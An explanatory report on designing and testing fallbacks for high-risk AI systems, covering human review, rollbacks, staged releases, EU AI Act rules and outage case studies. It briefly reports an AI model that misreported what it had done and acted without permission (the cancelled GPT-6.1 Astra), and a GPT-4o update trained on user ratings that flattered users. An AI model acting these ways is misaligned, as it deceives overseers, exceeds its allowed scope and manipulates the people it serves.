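Where the right answer is clear, an organisation can test its reviewers directly. The agency could put 50 invented applications with wrong scores into the normal workload and count the corrections. If case workers correct 20, their true correction rate is probably between 26% and 55%, which means they miss about half of the model's errors or more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a more specific measure, the rate at which wrong advice makes people abandon a correct first judgement. This requires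 people to record a decision before they see the advice, so the agency could collect it during blind reviews.

### What a workable human fallback needs

Reserve staff have to be both available and able to do the work. HMRC, for example, didn't think its temporary staff could manage the payroll check. The agency could instead name people in other departments who have recently worked on applications, and agree in advance how soon their managers will release them.

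Those people and the regular team both need practice without the software. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Practice also lets the team measure its capacity. If an outage also disables the tool that summarises each application, a file might take 15 minutes instead of 10. The team's limit would fall from 300 files a day to 200, leaving no spare capacity even on a normal day.

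Reviewers need the original evidence and permission to ask for more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the candidates' answers. A recruiter who reads only the transcript will repeat any transcription error, such as a missing "not", so the recruiter needs the recording. The agency's reviewers likewise need the applicant's payslips and telephone number. Reviewers also need clear rules about when to overrule the model, which the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for.

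Finally, the plan needs a limit on how many cases staff accept each day, and a default for the rest. With three reserve staff, the benefits team could take 400 of the 1,200 cases and give the other 800 people a provisional payment the same day. Staff should take the 400 cases where a wrong default would do the most harm. The agency has to choose them by a simple rule based on facts it can still trust, because the faulty data may also have distorted the model's estimates of urgency.

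## When does returning to an earlier model work as a backup?

If an update caused the fault, the employment agency can return to the previous version, which is called a rollback, and may not need reserve staff or provisional payments. The old version has already handled real cases, and a prepared organisation can restore it within hours. But a rollback removes only the faults that the update introduced, and the provider has to notice them first, which is difficult when nobody learns the right answers for months.

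### Releasing a new version in steps

A careful release starts with shadow deployment, in which the new model runs on live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. At the agency, the old model would keep sorting the queue while the new one scored the same applications. This would reveal crashes, slow responses, every case where the two versions disagree, and how many files the new version would send to staff.

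A shadow model's outputs aren't used in decisions, so running one doesn't show how they would affect people. The agency can't find out whether case workers would follow the new scores too readily, or whether applicants would start filling in the form differently. A lender also can't always tell whether the shadow model was right. If the old model rejects an applicant the shadow model would have approved, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

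The next step is a staged update, in which the new version decides a small share of cases, perhaps 5%, and the provider widens the release if the new version performs well. The agency can now measure real effects on people. It should choose the cases at random, because results from one quiet office may not apply to the others. Even a random sample will include few people from small groups. If the agency handles 1,000 applications a day and 2% of applicants live on short contracts, a 5% release includes about one of them a day.

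Full release exposes the new version to the full workload and to rare cases that earlier stages may have missed. The provider can keep the old version running on the same inputs for a while, without using its outputs, to keep comparing the two and to switch back quickly.

OpenAI went through most of these steps in April 2025 and still released a faulty update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The results of the company's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

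The release started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also uses these ratings in its trials with users, so it judged the update partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to get. A longer trial with the same measure might have produced equally good results.

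Returning to an earlier model is easiest when the new one hasn't been released. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, so users stayed on the existing version. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

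### How many cases does it take to notice?

Suppose the old version is wrong in 2% of cases and the new one in 3%. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. The number of cases it needs from each version, with known right answers, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

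Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. For error rates of 2% and 3%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases per version. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take about 1,100 cases per version, while a rise to 2.5% would take almost 14,000.

At ten minutes per file, staff need more than 630 hours to decide 3,800 applications afresh, and the same again to test the old version. Shadow deployment takes far less staff time because both versions score the same applications. Where they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't show which version is better. Suppose both versions are wrong in 1.5% of cases, only the old one is wrong in 0.5%, and only the new one is wrong in 1.5%. About 1,600 applications are then enough to detect the difference in error rates, and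 staff have to decide only the 32 or so on which the versions disagree, which takes little more than five hours.

This shortcut misses mistakes that both versions make, so it doesn't measure how good either version is. It also relies on case workers to give the right answer, but for a loan or a job, the true outcome is what the borrower or employee later does.

### When the truth arrives months later

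Suppose the agency learns whether a decision was right only after 13 weeks (65 working days), once appeals and tax records are in. The table assumes 1,000 applications a day and the same rise from 2% to 3%. The last column counts only the wrong decisions beyond the number the old version would have made.

| Share decided by the new version | Working days to collect 3,800 cases | Working days until the result | Additional wrong decisions by then |
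|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 | 141 | 70 |
| 10% | 38 | 103 | 103 |
| 50% | 8 | 73 | 365 |
| 100% | 4 | 69 | 690 |

A full release gives the fastest result but does almost ten times as much harm as a 5% release. It also forces the agency to compare the new version with older cases, which may differ for other reasons, such as the season. With a small release, the agency has to wait more than six months for a result, and few managers will hold back an update that long. They are more likely to widen the release after two weeks without apparent problems, before any outcomes have come in.

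While it waits for the appeals, the agency can track the share of applications the model approves, how many it refers to staff and how often case workers overrule it. A sudden jump after an update is a good reason to pause and investigate. But an improved model can also change these figures, and a model can get worse without changing any of them. Case workers therefore still need to check decisions at random, which can show whether the model has got worse sooner than the appeals would.

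### Checking every day

Once results arrive, the agency will want to look at them daily, but the test above is valid only if run once, at the end. If the agency repeats the test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

*Sequential tests* allow continuous checking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War. It keeps a running score that starts at 1:

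1. For each wrong decision, multiply the score by 0.03/0.02, which is 1.5.
2. For each right decision, multiply it by 0.97/0.98, which is about 0.99.
3. Roll back if the score reaches 20.

If the new version's true error rate is 2% or less, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the agency checks it. By the 1,000th case, 32 errors would be enough to trigger a rollback, compared with the 20 expected at a 2% error rate. The test catches a rise to 3% after about 1,400 cases on average, and a rise to 20% after fewer than 50.

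The test needs fewer than 3,800 cases mostly because it treats the old 2% as a known figure and looks only for a rise. If the agency measured that 2% in an easier year, the test will raise false alarms. Other sequential methods avoid this problem by comparing two versions that run side by side, but they need more cases. All of these methods have to wait for outcomes to arrive.

### What the provider has to keep

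A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are only one part of a working system. To restore an earlier version, the provider needs all of these as they were:

- the weights
- the preprocessing code, which turns an application into the model's inputs
- the thresholds, and any calibration of the scores
- the data formats, including the layout of the database
- for a language model, the prompts and settings
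- the dependencies, such as software libraries, compilers and server configuration.

If the provider restores only the weights, the system may give wrong answers without any error message. Suppose the old model expects yearly earnings but the new preprocessing code supplies monthly earnings. An applicant who earns €18,000 a year appears to earn €1,500, and almost everyone qualifies. Less obviously, a threshold set for the new model may let the old model decide cases it used to hand over to a person.

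Other systems may also have adapted to the new version. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. An update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. Rolling back the first system can have the same effect if the hospital has since adjusted the ward alarms to suit the new estimates.

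Restoring an earlier model's weights does not help when the fault lies elsewhere, as it did when users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) lists three causes: a routing error that affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour; a misconfiguration of some servers that corrupted outputs for several days; and a hidden compiler bug that affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

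Switching to an older model might not have helped either. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), added the much older Opus 3 to the list of affected models. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so no single cause stood out. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that they went unnoticed inside the company for too long.

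Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, the company made three separate changes around the models:

- On 4 March it lowered the default setting for how long the models reason. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed this on 10 April.
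- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed this on 20 April.

Each change was easy to undo, but finding which one to undo took much longer. The complaints looked like ordinary variation at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests that checked the prompt line by line showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to release such changes gradually and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

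A provider of a high-risk system should therefore give every combination of model, prompt, settings and code its own version number, and test returning to the previous combination before each release. It should also avoid changing several things at once. OpenAI's faulty update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

### Decisions that a rollback leaves in place

Returning to the old model doesn't undo what the new one decided. If the agency rolls back after 69 days of full release, the faulty version has already decided 69,000 applications. The log must record which version decided each case so the agency can identify those applications.

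The old model can help find the new model's wrong decisions. With the error rates used above, the two would disagree on about 1,380 of the 69,000 applications, and case workers could reread those in 230 hours. They would find 1,035 wrong decisions but miss another 1,035, because both models made the same mistake on those.

### When the old version is no longer a good backup

Two versions from the same provider were usually trained on much of the same data, so they are likely to share even more errors than models from different suppliers. If the agency rolls back after a complaint about the treatment of applicants with short contracts, the old version may well put the same woman at the back of the queue.

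The old version may also be out of date, and restoring it may bring back old security holes. Suppose parliament raised the income limit in January and the provider updated the model to use the new limit in February. After a rollback in March, the system would refuse people who now qualify. If the old version would get 5% of today's cases wrong, keeping the current one is better even if a fault has raised its error rate from 2% to 3%. The provider can measure the old version's error rate in advance by running it on a sample of current cases every month, and should stop listing it as a fallback once it does worse than the alternatives.

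A provider that rents its model from an online supplier may be unable to return to an earlier model because the supplier has withdrawn it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day and restored it for paying users only after complaints. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept their access, and suppliers usually give notice before ending such access. But the notice may be only a few months, which is short for a product that takes half a year to test.

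The contract can set a minimum notice period and forbid unannounced changes to the model. A provider that needs more certainty can keep a copy of an openly available model on its own servers, or use a written rule as the fallback.

### Does a rollback need a new assessment?

Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* turns a high-risk system into a new one. The European Commission's *Article 43* page confirms that the system must then go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. Schnurr explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

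Bug fixes will usually fall outside this definition. EU guidance on product rules treats software updates as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance. Retraining is harder to classify. Schnurr gives the example of a recruitment tool that an employer periodically retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its accuracy between groups. If the supplier replaces the language model inside the tool and accuracy changes significantly, whether the change meets the definition depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated such a replacement. A supplier that withdraws a model can therefore force a provider into a new assessment.

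The Act has no special rule for rollbacks. Under its definition, a rollback isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned it, named the version and assessed that version with its full configuration. An unplanned rollback is riskier because restoring old dependencies can involve a change of operating system or software architecture, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives as an example of a change that may affect compliance. If the agency's own IT staff make an unplanned change that counts as substantial, the agency becomes the provider of the modified system.

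In a new assessment, a provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of the system that the change doesn't affect. Providers that assess their own systems can also start immediately. The provider of a medical device that an outside body must assess could wait much longer, which makes an unplanned rollback almost useless in an emergency.

Some older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, and it's doubtful that returning to the old design would revive the exemption. For example, a provider might significantly redesign an exempt CV filter in 2028, have the new version assessed and then want to return to the old one, which nobody has assessed. The provider should therefore assess the old version as a fallback at the same time as the new one.

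The early steps of a release also raise legal questions. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests for Annex III systems under supervision. Among other conditions, the tester normally needs the consent of the people involved, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A provider that wants to release a substantially modified version in stages would have to meet these conditions or wait for the new conformity assessment. It is less clear whether shadow deployment counts as real-world testing, because the new version processes real applications but its outputs don't affect the decisions.

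Official answers may take some time. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers which systems are high-risk. In June 2026, Schnurr described the guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation.

### Planning changes in advance

Article 43 explicitly exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, and to their performance, from counting as substantial if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For other systems, the provider has to rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in the general definition of a substantial modification. Schnurr considers an update under a pre-declared plan likely to fall outside that definition, even when it recalibrates the model on new patients.

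The United States has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) together with the device. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes, specific enough for the FDA to evaluate them
2. a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users
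3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. The manufacturer must not release a retrained model under the plan if the model misses its pass mark.

The main difference is that the FDA can reject a plan that is too vague, whereas most providers of Annex III systems will approve their own. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could be tempted to write "the model may be retrained as necessary" and treat every later version as planned. An authority could object that nobody can assess a change described so loosely, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

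The FDA's format would suit an AI Act provider well, even where nobody requires it. The agency's supplier could specify which version to restore, how many errors trigger the rollback, who can order it and how long the old version may stay in use. It could then test the whole procedure as part of the first assessment.

### Correcting and reporting

If a system breaches the Act, returning to an earlier version can be the immediate correction that Article 20 requires, provided that version complies. If both versions have the fault, the provider has to disable the system or find another remedy.

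Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, even after a quick rollback. The report is normally due within 15 days of learning about the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so an update that leads a benefits system to discriminate could qualify even if nobody is injured.

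Returning to an earlier model can also destroy evidence. Under the same article, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. Before switching back, the provider should save the faulty version with its settings, logs and inputs. This takes little time if the provider already keeps complete versions for rollback.

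The EU's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring systems after their release, including a voluntary template. This leaves three months before the Annex III duties begin, about half the time the agency would need to evaluate a 5% release.

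## How have fallbacks performed when they were needed?

Official and first-hand reports describe four ways fallbacks have failed since 2023. A reserve system had the same fault as the main one, a manoeuvre meant to make a car safe injured a pedestrian, a remote support team got more requests than it could answer, and separate AI services stopped together because they relied on the same network. In most of these cases the fallback started as intended. Tests could have exposed some of the weaknesses earlier, but only if they covered the right inputs and the whole handover.

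### An identical reserve: Britain's air traffic failure

NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, uses software to read airlines' flight plans and send controllers the British part of each route. The main and reserve systems run in separate rooms with separate power and data feeds, but they use identical hardware and software.

On 28 August 2023, the main system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It identified the flight's exit point from British airspace as DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But in the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave British airspace long before entering it. The system disconnected itself to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The reserve system took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds, according to the Civil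 Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

NATS had specified how the software should handle duplicate codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that part when writing it. The system then processed more than 15 million flight plans without this kind of problem. Both companies told the review that the backup was mainly there for hardware failures, as on Ariane 5. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept data that had just stopped the main system from reaching the backup, which would not have required a second, separately written program.

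The remaining fallback was manual. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, which gradually went out of date, and staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800. NATS therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. This worked as a fail-safe plan, because the failure caused no reported safety incidents, but it had far too little capacity to serve as a backup. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

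NATS estimated that enough staff to enter 80% of the normal volume by hand would cost £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff prevented the whole loss, a failure of this size would have to happen at least once every seven to nine years to justify the expense. NATS also expected more typing errors, and the review accepted that the extra staff were not worthwhile.

Restarting the system did not help at first, because another system kept sending it the same flight plan. Engineers called the supplier only after four hours, and the supplier showed them how to isolate the plan about 20 minutes later. According to NATS's own report, they also found during the recovery that a database needed for start-up was on only one of the two servers. The other server could not complete its start-up checks if it started first.

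### A safe state that wasn't safe: Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and triggered a pull-over, which was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car drove off again with the pedestrian underneath and dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 km/h (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

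A cruder safeguard ended the manoeuvre. The trapped pedestrian caused a wheel to slip, and the car detected that it was not moving normally and slowed to a stop. Without this check, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The check worked even though the perception software still had not detected that anyone was under the car.

The technical investigation that Cruise commissioned identified no hardware or software failure. The fallback was dangerous because the car chose it based on an incorrect assessment of the crash. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged the opposite design.

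Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software and says an update would have kept the car still. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such collisions are too rare to find by test driving alone, but at that rate a fleet would average one to ten of them over 100 million miles. Waymo, a competitor, had passed that distance by the end of 2025.

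### An overloaded fallback: Waymo

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its fleet's deployment.

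The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service about 55 minutes later.

In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some were unrelated to dark traffic lights. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles. It also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times and that three vehicles obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself.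 Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking one another, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first.

The learned driving system mostly coped, as the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The fallback failed because one event triggered requests for help from many cars at once. A faulty data feed would cause the same problem for a benefits office. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars send fewer of them. This reduces the load on staff but removes some human checks in the conditions they were designed for. Waymo would not tell city officials how many vehicles it has per remote operator, so outsiders cannot judge whether the team is now large enough.

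The waiting cars also lacked a good second default, such as parking out of the way after a set time if it was safe. Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, but a Waymo car blocking an ambulance needed to move.

### Two suppliers, one network

The employment agency might use one supplier's language model and keep another's as a backup, but both could have been unavailable on 18 November 2025. An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, affected ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). The models may have been running normally, but many users could not reach them.

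The trigger was an input file for a machine-learning model that estimates whether a website visitor is a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database change had filled the file with duplicate entries. Cloudflare's traffic software allowed 200 input features and normally used about 60. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the software returned errors. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people.

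The older version's failure is more worrying for a system that makes decisions about people, because a default score of zero looks like a real result, while a crash is obvious. If the agency's software did the same, it could give every applicant the lowest priority or refuse them all without raising an alarm.

Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours by reverting to an earlier version of the file. Finding the cause took most of that time, partly because the system alternated between good and bad files. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, which made the problem look like an attack. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

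Redundancy can also cause an outage. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs three independent copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of its database service. On 19 October 2025, one delayed copy replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service in one region with no address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says the automatic system could not repair this, so engineers had to do it manually.

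Two other AWS safeguards made the disruption worse. Automatic checks took working equipment out of service until engineers switched off the automatic failover. The customer support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account data returned invalid responses, which locked customers out. The designers had planned for that system failing to respond, but not for it returning invalid responses. Customers who kept copies of their database in other regions could still use them, although changes took longer to reach those copies.

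The closest comparable event of 2026 has a less certain cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time on 3 September. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and OpenAI blamed a routing error.

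Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. That makes a link between the Claude and Grok outages plausible, but eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that timing alone does not prove one. ITPro also reports that users suggested people who lost Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation does not support this, but a backup supplier that can handle one customer's requests may still run out of capacity if many customers switch to it at once.

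A provider that relies on two suppliers should therefore ask each one which model, data centres, cloud services and network companies it uses. If the suppliers share any of these, the provider needs a further fallback that does not depend on what they share.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

The public rarely hears about fallbacks that work, but probably hears about some of those that fail. The British reports do not show how often the reserve system had successfully covered a hardware failure, so nobody can use them to calculate its overall reliability.

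Companies also control much of the evidence. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal safety regulator, according to Koopman. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the figures three weeks later.

The AI Act's incident reports will also overrepresent fallback failures, because a fallback that prevents serious harm usually leaves nothing to report. Providers could correct this by logging every time a fallback takes over, including when it succeeds. They would need many logged takeovers to estimate a failure rate.

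The cases also come from transport and internet services. They show how a fallback can fail, but not how often one would fail in a benefits office or a bank.

### Testing the fallback and the switch

*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose to test whether the monitor detects it and the fallback takes over. The agency could disconnect the wages register, submit a damaged file or make the model give everyone the same score. It should do this on a test copy first, so that a failed test doesn't harm real applicants.

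It is hard to choose which faults to test. NATS considered the combination of circumstances that stopped its system extremely hard to predict. But engineers could have tested how the reserve responded to a failure without predicting the cause. They could have made the main system reject an arbitrary flight plan, then checked whether the reserve received the same plan and stopped too.

A *rehearsed switchover* moves real work to the fallback for a limited time and then back. It can reveal expired passwords, missing data and untrained staff. NATS, for example, had data terminals at a second control centre but had not trained the staff there to enter complete flight plans. Rehearsals also show whether people can follow the written procedure. Cruise had a plan for responding to crashes, but its staff abandoned it during the incident because it involved too much manual work.

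The agency should test the switch separately, because it can fail to act or act when nothing is wrong. The tests should cover cases where the main model gives no answer, a late answer, or a plausible but wrong one. The agency should also limit how much an automatic switch can shut down at once. AWS is adding such a limit, along with tests of a recovery process for which it had no established procedure.

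### How often should a provider test?

A standby system can break without anyone noticing, because nobody is using it. Engineers call this a dormant fault. If such faults occur at random at a rate λ (lambda), and tests take place at intervals of T, the chance that the backup is already broken when the main system fails is roughly:

λ × T / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault can appear at any time between two tests, so on average it has been there for half the interval when the next test finds it. The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, that repairs are immediate and that λ × T is small.

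Suppose the agency's standby server develops a dormant fault once every five years on average, so λ is 0.2 per year. With one test a year, the chance that it is already broken when needed is 0.2 × 1 / 2, or 10%. The last column of the table assumes that the main system fails twice a year, for unrelated reasons.

| Time between tests | Chance the standby is already broken | Both fail, on average |
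|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | every 5 years |
| Three months | 2.5% | every 20 years |
| One month | 0.8% | every 60 years |
| One week | 0.2% | every 260 years |

If nobody tests the standby for five years, the chance that it is broken by the end is about 63%.

A quick test may find only some faults. Suppose a monthly check confirms that the server responds, which detects 60% of dormant faults, and only a full switchover once a year detects the rest. The chance that the standby is broken is then 0.6 × 0.8% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 4.5%. Faults that the monthly check misses account for 4 of those 4.5 percentage points, so a second full switchover each year would help more than running the quick check weekly.

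The formula covers faults that develop over time, such as an expired certificate or a data format changed only on the main system, but not design faults present from the start. The British flight-plan software went into service with such a fault in September 2018, and its reserve could have passed a switchover test every month for almost five years. Engineers have to vary the inputs between tests to find such faults.
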